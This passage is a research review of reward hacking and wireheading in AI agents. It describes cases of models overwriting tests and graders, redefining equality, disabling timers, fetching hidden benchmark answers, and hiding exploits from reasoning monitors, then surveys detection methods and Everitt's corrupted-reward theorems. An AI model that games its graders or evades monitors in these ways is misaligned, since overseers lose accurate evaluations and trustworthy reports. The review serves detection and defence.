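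Wu and Tang call the first phase failed hacking, but the models may not have been trying to cheat yet. Coding models often add tests to their answers out of habit, and a model trying to cheat would have little reason to write checks that its own code might fail. The print statements are harder to explain as habit. Either way, the models overwrote the test function before training had ever rewarded them for it, and getting to that action is the main obstacle in the policy-gradient argument. After that, the models only had to find a version that worked during training.

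Whether and how soon the models returned to tampering depended on how much reward they could get by solving problems. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but the weaker Llama did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could influence each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting the tests. This fits the calculation in which an agent compares the rewards for tampering and for working, though training can produce the same pattern without the model comparing them.

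By the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9 per cent of its answers to new problems and Llama in 78.9 per cent. When Wu and Tang removed the write access, Phi-4-mini solved 1.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 15.2 per cent for a copy trained without write access. For Llama, the figures were 1.9 and 6.8 per cent.

### What the coding models represented internally

Wu and Tang then looked at the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving someone and knowing that one is being evaluated. The two sentences in a pair were alike except for the concept, and none was about programming. The average difference between the hidden states for the two sentences gives a direction:

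d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ is the hidden state for the sentence with the concept, and h⁻ is the hidden state for the sentence without it. Projecting a new hidden state onto d measures how strongly the concept is present. The directions barely changed during training, so the researchers could use the same measure throughout.

The shortcut score rose with the rate of tampering and stayed flat in models without write access. A randomly chosen tampering answer had a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen answer without tampering about 97 per cent of the time. In the same comparison, directions for wordiness, formality and coding style did little better than chance, at 51 to 57 per cent. The scores for deception and for awareness of evaluation followed tampering much less closely than the shortcut score did. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent tampering mainly as an opportunistic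 shortcut.

However, the name "shortcut" may be too narrow. In one example sentence, the speaker plans to maximise a score by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and in another includes the keywords that an evaluator looks for. These sentences describe gaming a measure, so the direction could equally represent an interest in the score, and the method can't distinguish a model that takes the easy route from one that seeks reward.

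Some evidence suggests that the direction affects behaviour. When Wu and Tang removed it from the hidden states as the models generated answers during training, tampering fell to 72.3 per cent in Phi-4-mini and 53.4 per cent in Llama. Reducing the reward of answers with high shortcut scores worked better, cutting tampering to 24.9 and 15.1 per cent. When a separate language model penalised answers that looked like cheating, the rates were 31.6 and 23.6 per cent. None of these methods stopped tampering entirely. Wu and Tang acknowledge that it is usually simpler to deny a model write access to its tests, but they granted access to study what would follow.

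### The safety gridworlds revisited

The *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind researchers published in 2017, are small puzzles with two scores, one that the agent sees and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the puzzles into text and gave them to four larger language models. One of the puzzles is the tomato-watering grid that Opryshko and colleagues also used, in which a bucket makes every plant look watered.

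| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Çağatan and Zhao consider the gaps consistent with exploiting the bucket. But the prompts showed only the grid, the agent's position and the possible actions, and did not mention tomatoes, goals or rewards. Any model that stepped on the bucket may therefore have done so without information about its effect. The highest possible observed reward was about 55, so none of the models came close to using the bucket as a reward maximiser would.

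Such scores can also mislead in the other direction. In a different puzzle, the agent should allow a special tile to switch it off, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score. But its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an object to collect. After the tile switched it off, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles, not including the tomato one. The two puzzles with separate hidden scores involve ordinary reward hacking. In a boat race, the models learned to step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden reward stayed near 0. The models showed no such gap before training. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and more precise credit for individual steps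 made no lasting difference.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, since the models settle on the first behaviour that earns reward and never try the intended one. In the boat race, even a model that had tried both completing laps and stepping back and forth would also have had little incentive to prefer laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the only untrained model that completed laps, earned an observed reward of about 24, hardly more than it could have got by stepping back and forth. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, could have roughly doubled their reward by doing the task.

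### Frontier models that alter their graders

In all these experiments, the researchers built in a way for the agent to tamper with its reward. Large commercial models have found ways that nobody intended, mostly on programming tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that tests of agents are especially vulnerable because agents can often write and run code or use the internet, which may give them access to the grader.

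*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies cheating by what the model exploits, whereas reports usually count every kind together. It puts rewriting tests and tampering with reward in one class, separate from flattering answers, invented reasoning and manipulating a judge. Only cases in that class resemble wireheading under its narrower definitions.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) contains some of the clearest examples. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, found three different methods in OpenAI's o3:

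- Asked to write a program that solves contest problems, o3 replaced the function that judged solutions with one that always reported success.
- On another task, it redefined what "equal" meant, so that any comparison between its output and the correct answer came out true.
- Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, it searched the running program for the correct answer that the grader had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the work to finish.

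The first two change how the grader works. The third combines an ordinary hack, copying the answer, with a false input to the timer.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on its general set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could usually read the whole scoring function. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. These figures include all kinds of reward hacking, so it is unknown how often o3 altered graders. They are probably too low, since each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

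The model could often identify these hacks as unwanted. After it had planned one of them, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Instructions not to hack made little difference. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results for one task, with 20 runs per prompt. The model hacked in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, 70 per cent when told not to reward hack and 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences may be due to chance.

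These scores weren't rewards, as METR points out. Nothing o3 did in the tests changed its parameters, so the cheating is indirect evidence of what earlier training had reinforced. Rogero also quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, when their scores did serve as rewards. During a programming task, one model wrote, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Whether this amounts to altering the grader depends on how the tests used that function, but it is closer to wireheading than a similar trick in an evaluation, because the resulting score could change what the model learned.

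Most of the 2026 cases that Rogero collects are attempts to obtain answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic recorded two successes and sixteen failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate answers that contained code for exposing a task's hidden tests. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. The attack was far more serious than redefining an equals sign, but the harm a case does is not what determines whether it counts as wireheading. On Rogero's account, the models were looking for answers and did not alter a grader.

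Some cases are hard to classify as either wireheading or ordinary reward hacking. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of findings about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task in which Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model. Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the clock measured only a quick lookup. The clock worked as designed, but Mythos Preview controlled what it measured. In another task, Mythos Preview trained a forecasting program on the grader's test data, which is an ordinary reward hack.

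Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Anthropic's later Claude models showed hidden signs of knowing about a grader in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments where hacking was a high risk. It also reports that the model was actively trying to exploit the grader in 6 per cent. Exploiting a grader can mean anything from writing answers it will score highly to rewriting the grader itself, so these figures don't show how often the models tampered with it.

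It is also unclear whether the problem grows with ability. Of the studies Rogero reviews, two found that more capable models generally cheat more, though one developer's models were an exception in each, and a third found the opposite. However, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour.

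### An assessment of the evidence

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published an assessment of 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to a loss of control over AI, including reward hacking. Three members of the team independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the subject fully and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They rated each of these points as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient.

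A study with even one "insufficient" rating is labelled speculative. Otherwise, a positive finding is "weakly plausible" if most of the ratings call for caution and "highly plausible" if most are reasonable. The labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is.

Uuk and colleagues rated reward hacking weakly plausible, on the basis of two studies. They gave the experiment by Denison and colleagues a caution on all three points. Its models rarely tampered with a reward function, and did so only after a special training sequence that developers might never use. They judged the other study, of reasoning models that cheat at specified tasks, reasonable as a measurement but gave it cautions on the other two points, partly because its prompts might have influenced the models. They note that the studies measured different things, since only the first involved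 changing a reward function. They accept that models can behave in these ways, but consider it unsettled whether models would do so under natural conditions.

The rating is reasonable for those two studies, but it covers only part of the evidence. The search ended in August 2025, before the other training experiments described here appeared. Those would probably not have raised the rating much, because in each of them researchers put a grade, a button or a test function within the agent's reach. The assessment also left out most blog posts, and METR's findings first appeared in one. Those findings and the reasoning from OpenAI's training runs are directly relevant to natural conditions, because nobody had set out to make those graders easy to alter. They show that such behaviour arises without a special curriculum, but they come from selected cases and don't establish how often it does.

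Uuk and colleagues argue that no responsible researcher could create fully realistic conditions for testing the most dangerous abilities, so a rating may stay low even if the danger is real. They recommend more realistic test environments, independent evaluators and a system for reporting incidents after deployment, but warn that the worst incidents might go unnoticed or be impossible to reverse.

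## What wireheading would look like from outside

An agent that controls its reward channel can get the same reward whether it does its task well or badly. Most outward signs of wireheading follow from this, and developers can look for them without first working out the agent's goals. But honest agents can produce all of these signs too, so developers need a comparison to interpret each one.

| Sign | Measurement | Comparison | Innocent explanation |
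|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but performance on the task doesn't | Observed reward and an independent measure of the task, throughout training | A copy of the agent whose reward comes through a channel it can't reach | Overconfidence, or a faulty independent measure |
| Reward stays at its maximum however hard the task is | Reward on easy, hard and impossible versions of a task | An outside grader's scores for the same work | Real skill, or tasks that are all too easy |
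| Effort goes into reaching or guarding the channel | Edits to grading code, attempts to open protected files, share of steps spent on either | An agent for which the same actions have no effect on reward | Random exploration, debugging or an assigned repair |
| Behaviour changes when the agent loses control of the channel or has to pay for it | Task performance and tampering before and after the change | The same agent on the same tasks with its access intact | The agent needed the access for honest work |
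| Evaluators that used to agree diverge | The gap between their scores over time | Their usual gap on work of the same kind | A new kind of work, or a change in one evaluator |

### Reward that stops following the task

In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, reward for summaries rose while accuracy stayed low, but the model also overrated its summaries when its grades did not affect its reward. A high grade for poor work can therefore come from overconfidence alone. Only comparing the two conditions shows how much of the gap between grades and accuracy came from the reward.

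*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) builds a similar comparison into a test for coding agents. An agent edits a small machine-learning project to improve its score on test data, and it can also edit the script that computes the score. When the researchers lock the evaluation, a clean copy of the script outside the agent's workspace computes the score instead. The framework also checks whether the agent has changed the script and logs which data files the training program opens.

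Atinafu and Cohen call a mismatch between the agent's score and the reference score inconclusive evidence of tampering unless the script has changed or the training program has opened test data. In a control condition where the agent changed nothing, the scores still differed in 7 of 120 episodes with one language model and 4 of 120 with another.

A reward near its maximum is weak evidence of wireheading, because skilled agents reach it too. Metoyer's grid experiments capped the relief reward at 0.75 per episode, and agents with a reset button averaged 0.71 to 0.74. In settings without the button where every agent solved the task, the averages ranged from 0.56 to 0.74.

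Developers can learn more from how reward varies with difficulty. Suppose a coding agent passes 95 per cent of easy problems and 40 per cent of hard ones. If it becomes a better programmer, it should pass more of the hard problems but still fail some. If it has overwritten the grader, both figures jump to 100 per cent. Developers can also include a problem with no correct solution, such as finding a whole number that is both even and odd. Any reward for it must come from a fault or from cheating. An agent that expects scrutiny could still avoid detection by setting its reward at a plausible level instead of the maximum.

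### Effort spent on the channel

The number of times an agent tries to tamper depends on how long it has to try. Metoyer planned to call an agent a heavy tamperer if it pressed the reset button more than five times per episode. All 80 agents with the button passed that threshold, but an agent choosing actions at random would have passed it too. The label mostly reflected the length of the episodes, so the share of steps spent pressing the button is a better measure.

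That share should also be compared with the share for agents for which the same action does nothing. In one of Metoyer's settings, agents with a working button pressed it on 27 per cent of steps, and agents with a dead button pressed it on none. In another, the figures were 9.6 and 8.1 per cent, so whether the button worked made little difference to how often agents pressed it.

In Atinafu and Cohen's test, agents tried to change the evaluation script in half of the episodes, though their instructions only asked for a better score. The rate was the same for both language models, and two kinds of agent contributed equal numbers of episodes, so one kind may have always edited the script while the other never did. The researchers also counted any edit to the script as an attempt, which would include a harmless correction. But in the episodes they classed as compromised, the reported scores were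 clearly higher than the trusted ones.

Edits are more serious when they outlast the episode. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that connects a language model to its tools and tests. Later versions inherit these changes, so one disabled check can affect every evaluation after it, and further changes can add to the damage. The audit therefore examines how the code changes from one version to the next, not only whether the agent cheated on a particular task.

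Developers could test for guarding by restoring the original grading code and seeing whether the agent changes it back. They would have to rule out an automatic build script as the cause of the change.

An observer can't tell from a log of actions whether the agent knew it was exploiting a weakness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes outcome monitoring, which checks whether scores still match independent quality, from trace monitoring, which looks for attempts to exploit the evaluation, including in the agent's written reasoning. In one experiment it describes, a separate model that read the reasoning caught substantially more hacks than one that saw only actions, even though it was weaker than the model it was watching. But when training strongly penalised what the monitor caught, agents kept exploiting the evaluation while writing reasoning that looked harmless.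 Developers who want to keep using the reasoning as evidence therefore have to limit how much they train against it.

### Taking control away

If an agent's reward depends on controlling the channel, removing that control should change its reward or its behaviour. Metoyer's agents, for example, learned the task far more often without the reset button, or with a large enough penalty for each press.

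Outside a simulation, the lock may remove access the agent legitimately needs. A coding agent that can't edit test files will do worse when its job includes writing tests, whether or not it has ever cheated. The comparison therefore works best on tasks that don't require that access.

In Atinafu and Cohen's test, locking the evaluation reduced successful tampering from half of the episodes to none. It increased the median running time by 25 to 31 per cent, although full protection added only about 2 per cent when the agent changed nothing. Scripted attacks still got at the test data every time when only the evaluation was locked, and altered the evaluation every time when only the test data was locked, but locking both stopped them.

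A lock can also remove evidence of tampering. In the locked conditions, the framework replaced the agent's reported score with the trusted one, so the two could no longer differ. Developers who checked only for a mismatch would not notice if the agent kept trying to change the script.

### Evaluators that stop agreeing

An agent that controls one evaluator but not another will tend to make their scores diverge. The share of tests that a coding agent passes might rise from 60 to 100 per cent, for example, while reviewers go on approving about 60 per cent of its work. An observer can't tell from these figures which evaluator is wrong, because the agent may have edited the tests or may have started writing code that works but is hard to read. Agreement between evaluators doesn't prove that the reward channel is sound, because they can make the same error.

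A faulty reference causes a different confusion, because it can make accurate judges look as if the agent had fooled them all in the same way. Suppose two judges correctly score an answer at 0.7, but the developers' reference puts it at 0.5. Both judges then seem to overrate the answer by 0.2. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that independent noise in a reference looks exactly like an error common to all the judges and doesn't change how much they disagree. Developers therefore need some evidence about the quality of the reference before they conclude that an agent has corrupted a whole panel.

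### Telling wireheading from other reward hacking

Reward that rises without better work and evaluators that disagree are signs of reward hacking in general. The boat that circled a lagoon would show both, since its score rose while it lost every race, and any spectator would have disagreed with the score. Reward that stays at its maximum is slightly stronger evidence of wireheading, because the reward from ordinary hacks may have no upper limit. When Metoyer gave agents an uncapped bonus for events such as picking up a key, all 20 learned to repeat them, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. Metoyer calls this farming and distinguishes it from wireheading, because the reward program still works as written.

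Effort spent on the reward channel is a more specific sign of wireheading, and so is a change in behaviour when the agent loses control of that channel. The most direct check is to score the same work again with a clean copy of the reward program and inputs the agent hasn't touched. The boat would get the same high score, as would code that recognises test inputs and returns the expected answers. A model that had edited its tests to accept any code would lose its reward.

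Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking into four levels, and rescoring an agent's work with a clean copy of the evaluator separates the fourth level from the other three. An agent that had rewritten tests or altered logs or sensors should lose its reward, provided that the clean copy doesn't rely on anything the agent changed, while one that had padded its answers, invented plausible reasoning or exploited a judge's blind spots would keep it.

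That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. *BenchShield* (2026) describes two runs on Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark for agents, that received full reward even though the verifier, the program that checks the work, was isolated from the agent:

- In a task that required a proof in the language Lean, the agent submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that switched off the final check.
- In another task, the agent found the public source of the benchmark, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format.

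Downloading answers is ordinary reward hacking. The Lean case is close to reward function tampering, but rescoring could miss it because the setting is part of the submitted work. A clean verifier that applies the setting will accept the proof again. *BenchShield* concludes that developers have to examine the whole path from the agent's actions to its reward, since protecting the verifier covers only one part.

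### Stress-testing the evaluator

Even if the reward program is intact, a higher score may come from features that the evaluator overrates. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) developed evaluator stress tests for this problem. According to Afrin and Shihab, these tests change the work in controlled ways to separate improvements in content from the evaluator's sensitivity to exploitable features. A sound evaluator's score should change when the content does but stay about the same when only an irrelevant feature changes.

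Suppose an agent's summaries scored 0.60 before training and 0.80 afterwards. The developers remove headings and confident phrases from both sets without changing any factual claim:

| | Original score | Score without headings and confident phrases | Part due to presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| After training | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Gain | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

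Removing the presentation cuts the gain from 0.20 to 0.07. The calculation assumes that the editing left the content unchanged, which someone has to check. It also assumes that presentation doesn't matter, but headings may make a long summary easier to use.

*RubricRobustness* tests automatic graders that score answers against a long list of criteria written by experts. It takes answers that a grader has already scored and damages their content by reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. If the score hardly changes when statements come to mean their opposites, a high score is weak evidence that an answer is right.

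Developers can also catch wireheading by deliberately damaging the agent's work and checking whether its score falls. If the agent has replaced its grader with a program that always returns 1, the score will stay the same. A grader that never worked would behave the same way, so developers should run the test before the agent gets access to the grader and repeat it later.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) requires designers to check each task's reward before using the task in training. They write two genuine solutions and several scripted attempts to cheat, and release the task only if the solutions receive a reward of 1 and the cheats receive 0. Both go through the same recorded process as a model's own attempts. The check covers only the cheats that designers have thought of, and a capable agent may find others.

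### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if wireheading is rare. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of cases and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of sound episodes, and 1 episode in 1,000 is a case. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are cases and the test catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 are sound, but the test flags 1,998 of them. The probability that an alarm is right is therefore

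90/(90 + 1,998) ≈ 4.3 per cent

Developers would have to investigate about 23 alarms for every case of wireheading they found. If they penalised the agent automatically after each alarm, nearly all the penalties would be for episodes in which it had not wireheaded.

The same test is much more useful where tampering is common:

| Share of episodes that are cases | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
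| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% |

The last row corresponds to the rate in Atinafu and Cohen's test, so a detector that works well there could still be nearly useless on ordinary work. Their caution about mismatched scores makes sense for the same reason. If developers treated every mismatch as an alarm, the 7 false ones in 120 episodes would give a false-alarm rate of 5.8 per cent. At 1 case in 1,000, only about 1.5 per cent of alarms would be right, even if the check caught 90 per cent of cases.

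A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is also as accurate as the first, about 67 per cent of the alarms that both tests raise would be correct, up from 4.3 per cent with one test. But if both tests compare the reward with the same faulty reference, they may raise the same false alarms, in which case the second adds little.

### Verifier errors and audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, examined what developers can learn when the verifier itself is their only source of information. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks or accepted errors. Average reward is the share of responses it accepts, so it can rise while correctness falls:

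| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 42% | 40% |
| Accepted errors | 18% | 40% |
| Rejected responses | 40% | 20% |
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In this invented example, the share of errors among accepted responses rises from 30 to 50 per cent. If p is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q is the share of those that are errors, correctness falls whenever

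p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

The left side is the correctness lost because accepted responses are increasingly wrong. The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

Moya and colleagues identify two causes of a rising q. First, training reinforces accepted errors along with correct responses, so errors that are already common are reinforced more. Second, whatever makes correct responses more likely than rejected ones may also favour errors over correct responses. This second effect can instead favour correct responses over errors, and can outweigh the first.

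In simple simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 10 per cent, correctness and reward rose together. At 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout. At 30 per cent, it rose at first and then fell, so early progress didn't guarantee that further training would help.

The main negative result is that even a complete training record can't reveal whether the verifier accepted wrong responses. Training uses the verifier's decisions and never the true answers, so the prompts, responses, rewards and changes to the model would be the same whether every accepted response was correct or half were wrong. A monitor that used only this record and raised an alarm in 90 per cent of bad training runs would also raise one in 90 per cent of equally likely good runs. No automatic correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer errors without also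 risking fewer correct responses.

The result doesn't rule out detection by someone who reads the responses and knows the subject, because that reader has knowledge about correctness that, according to the proof, the record lacks.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that got those two right and earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model started from examples of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

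Audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct, reversed this. The researchers used the results to make the audited errors less likely, after removing the part of each correction that would have changed how fast acceptance was rising. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so any reduction in errors then became a gain in correct responses. Correctness reached 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted response and 95.2 per cent when they audited about a quarter.

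This is an ordinary reward hack, because the model never changed the verifier. The audits were also perfectly accurate, and checking a quarter of accepted answers by hand would take a lot of work. Detecting a common problem takes much less. After the ordinary training, about 98 per cent of accepted answers were wrong, so one random audit would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If only 1 per cent were wrong, a 95 per cent chance of finding an error would require about 300 random audits, and if 1 in 1,000 were wrong, it would require about 3,000.

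### A reference the agent doesn't control

All the signs in the table depend on something outside the agent's control, such as an independent measure, a clean copy of the grader or a disconnected button. Without such a check, a sound signal and a corrupt one can look identical. A log of 1,000 perfect rewards might come from an agent that solved every problem or from a grader that now returns 1 for anything, and more rewards from the same source wouldn't show which. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved a related impossibility theorem for agents that learn from corrupted rewards.

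Protecting a reference from the agent depends partly on limiting what the agent can access. *Signed RL Environments* requires reward to depend on evidence that the agent cannot write, and an offline verifier checks that evidence. A test report written by the agent wouldn't qualify, because it could describe a test that never ran.

But a measure can become less reliable even if the agent has no access to it and developers never train on it. A forum post about work at Aether Research, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, reports preliminary experiments with language-model monitors and with probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Training a model against a monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less reliable, and vice versa. The post recommends that developers rely on a held-out measure only if they have a theoretical or experimental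 reason to think it will stay reliable through the training.

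## How independent evaluators can expose a corrupted reward

An agent that sees only its own rewards can't tell a sound reward channel from a corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues proved this in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards and worked out what further information would let the agent do so. In their model, a corruption function C turns the true (intended) reward Ṙ(s) of each state s into the observed reward R̂(s). The agent sees its current state and the observed reward. It knows which true rewards and corruption functions are possible, but not which ones it faces.

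They measure failure by regret, which is the true reward the best policy for the agent's world would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. Worst-case regret is the agent's highest regret across all the worlds it might be in.

### Worlds that look identical

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a No Free Lunch theorem for the case where every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. In that case, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst policy.

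The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function first reverses this change:

C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore C(s, Ṙ(s)), as in the original. The agent has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

Take the robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, and suppose it could bake cakes instead:

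| | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in the original world | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the robot spends a share x of its time baking, its average true reward is 0.8x in the original world and 1 − 0.8x in the mirror world. The highest averages it could get are 0.8 and 1, so its regret is 0.8 − 0.8x in the original and 0.8x in the mirror. These always add up to 0.8, so its regret is at least 0.4 in one of the two worlds, which is half the worst possible regret.

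The general proof follows the same steps. Over t time steps in the original world, let M be the highest total true reward any policy could get, m the lowest, and G the agent's own total. In the mirror world the highest total is t − m and the agent gets t − G. The two regrets add up to

(M − G) + [(t − m) − (t − G)] = M − m

so the larger of them is at least half of M − m. But M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

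Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because if any corruption is possible, observed reward has no connection to true reward. In practice, the result shows that designers have to assume something about how rewards go wrong.

### Why seeking the true reward isn't enough

One plausible assumption is that some states are safe and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. A safe state might be the laboratory where the designers built the agent and checked its sensors. Everitt and colleagues also assumed an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful.

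They then compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that tries to maximise true reward and treats observed reward only as evidence of it. Both can do equally badly, with an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step when there are n risky states, or 0.9 when there are ten.

The agent that maximises observed reward can fail because a corrupt state may have the highest observed reward. The agent that seeks true reward fails because it lacks information. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one that seems best given the evidence. But the same observations also fit a world where that state has the lowest true reward, 0.1, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. This requires only two wrong observations, so the assumption allows it whenever q is at least 2. The agent behaves the same way in that world and gets 0.1 per step instead of 1.

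This limits value reinforcement learning. Treating reward as evidence can remove the agent's motive to corrupt it, but the agent may still be unable to recognise existing corruption. The result concerns the worst case, so such an agent could still do well in a typical world. Quantilisation also reduces the loss when corrupt states are rare, but it doesn't identify them.

### Learning about a state from somewhere else

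The agent cannot detect the corruption because it gets evidence about each state's reward only while in that state. The robot's only evidence about the value of standing in the shower comes from a sensor that fails there, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

Decoupled feedback is feedback about a situation or action other than the agent's current situation or latest action. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful. In the formal model, R̂ₛ(s′) is the reward the agent observes for state s′ while in state s. Corruption depends on where the agent is, so a fault in the shower doesn't affect what the robot learns about the shower while it is in the kitchen.

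Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. An agent with decoupled feedback receives a report on both states from each state, and both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second.

| Possible true rewards (first state, second state) | States that must be corrupt, ordinary feedback | States that must be corrupt, decoupled feedback |
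|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Second | Both |
| 0, 1 | None | None |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |
| 1, 1 | First | Both |

The ordinary agent can rule out only the third row. The agent with decoupled feedback can rule out every row except the second, so it can determine the true rewards. This works because the two reports match. If they had differed, the agent could have inferred that one state was corrupt, but it would have needed a third report to tell which.

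### One safe source, or a majority

The general theorem requires that the agent can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. The agent can then learn the whole true reward function in finite expected time.

The proof has two parts. First, a report from a safe state is correct by assumption. Second, among 2q + 1 reports, at most q are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. The correct reports all agree, so a majority vote gives the true reward. With q = 2, five sources are enough, because three correct reports outvote two false ones even if the false ones agree.

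The agent then only has to collect the reports, which it can do by wandering at random until it has received every report from every state. The proof gives an upper limit on the expected time:

4 × D × A²ᴰ × S³

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and D is the expected number of steps, by the quickest route, between the two states that are furthest apart. With 25 states, four actions and D = 5, the limit is about 330 billion steps. The formula proves that learning finishes, but it doesn't indicate how long a sensible agent would need. A second theorem shows that, with richer feedback, the average regret of the agent seeking true reward falls to zero, which it did not do before.

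The sources in the proof are states, but the counting works equally well for people or programs that evaluate the agent's work. What matters is that at most q are wrong about any given question. Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to several ways of teaching an agent:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if no reward is corrupt, because each state has a single source.
- Inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case. A person's actions mostly reveal the value of states that are a few steps away, so there may be too few sources.
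- Stories can describe any situation and the agent can hear them in many places, so a majority may be available.
- Careful human evaluations can reach the agent in the laboratory, which provides a safe source.

They expect an agent that combines several kinds of evidence to be safest. But their assumption suits faulty sensors better than faulty judgement. A supervisor who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will give the same answer in every room, so asking again from a different room won't expose the mistake.

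### When most evaluators are wrong

In *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) tested what happens when false reports outnumber true ones. In one experiment, an agent crossed a grid with a goal worth 20 points, lava worth −50, and a "candy" square worth −0.1. Four-fifths of the evaluators falsely reported that the candy was worth 10 points. Agents that used the mean or the median of the reports pursued the candy. In a separate test with ten options, a standard method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others also failed once 60 per cent of the evaluators were biased.

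Their remedy is a modern version of the single safe source. The agent occasionally receives a trusted check, such as the true cost of stepping in lava, and uses it to judge the evaluators. After each check, an evaluator's weight w changes according to the difference between its report y and the trusted value z:

new w = w × exp(−η × |y − z|)

The constant η sets how quickly trust changes. The biased evaluators reported −1 for lava instead of −50, an error of 49. Suppose there are five evaluators with equal weights, four of them biased, and η is 0.1. A single check multiplies each biased evaluator's weight by about 0.007, which reduces their combined share of the total weight from 80 per cent to about 3 per cent. With this method, the agent reached the right behaviour even when 80 per cent of evaluators were biased, but it failed when all of them were.

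The checks covered lava, while the harmful lie was about candy. The method worked because the same evaluators lied about both. An evaluator that was truthful about lava and lied only about candy would pass every check and keep its influence.

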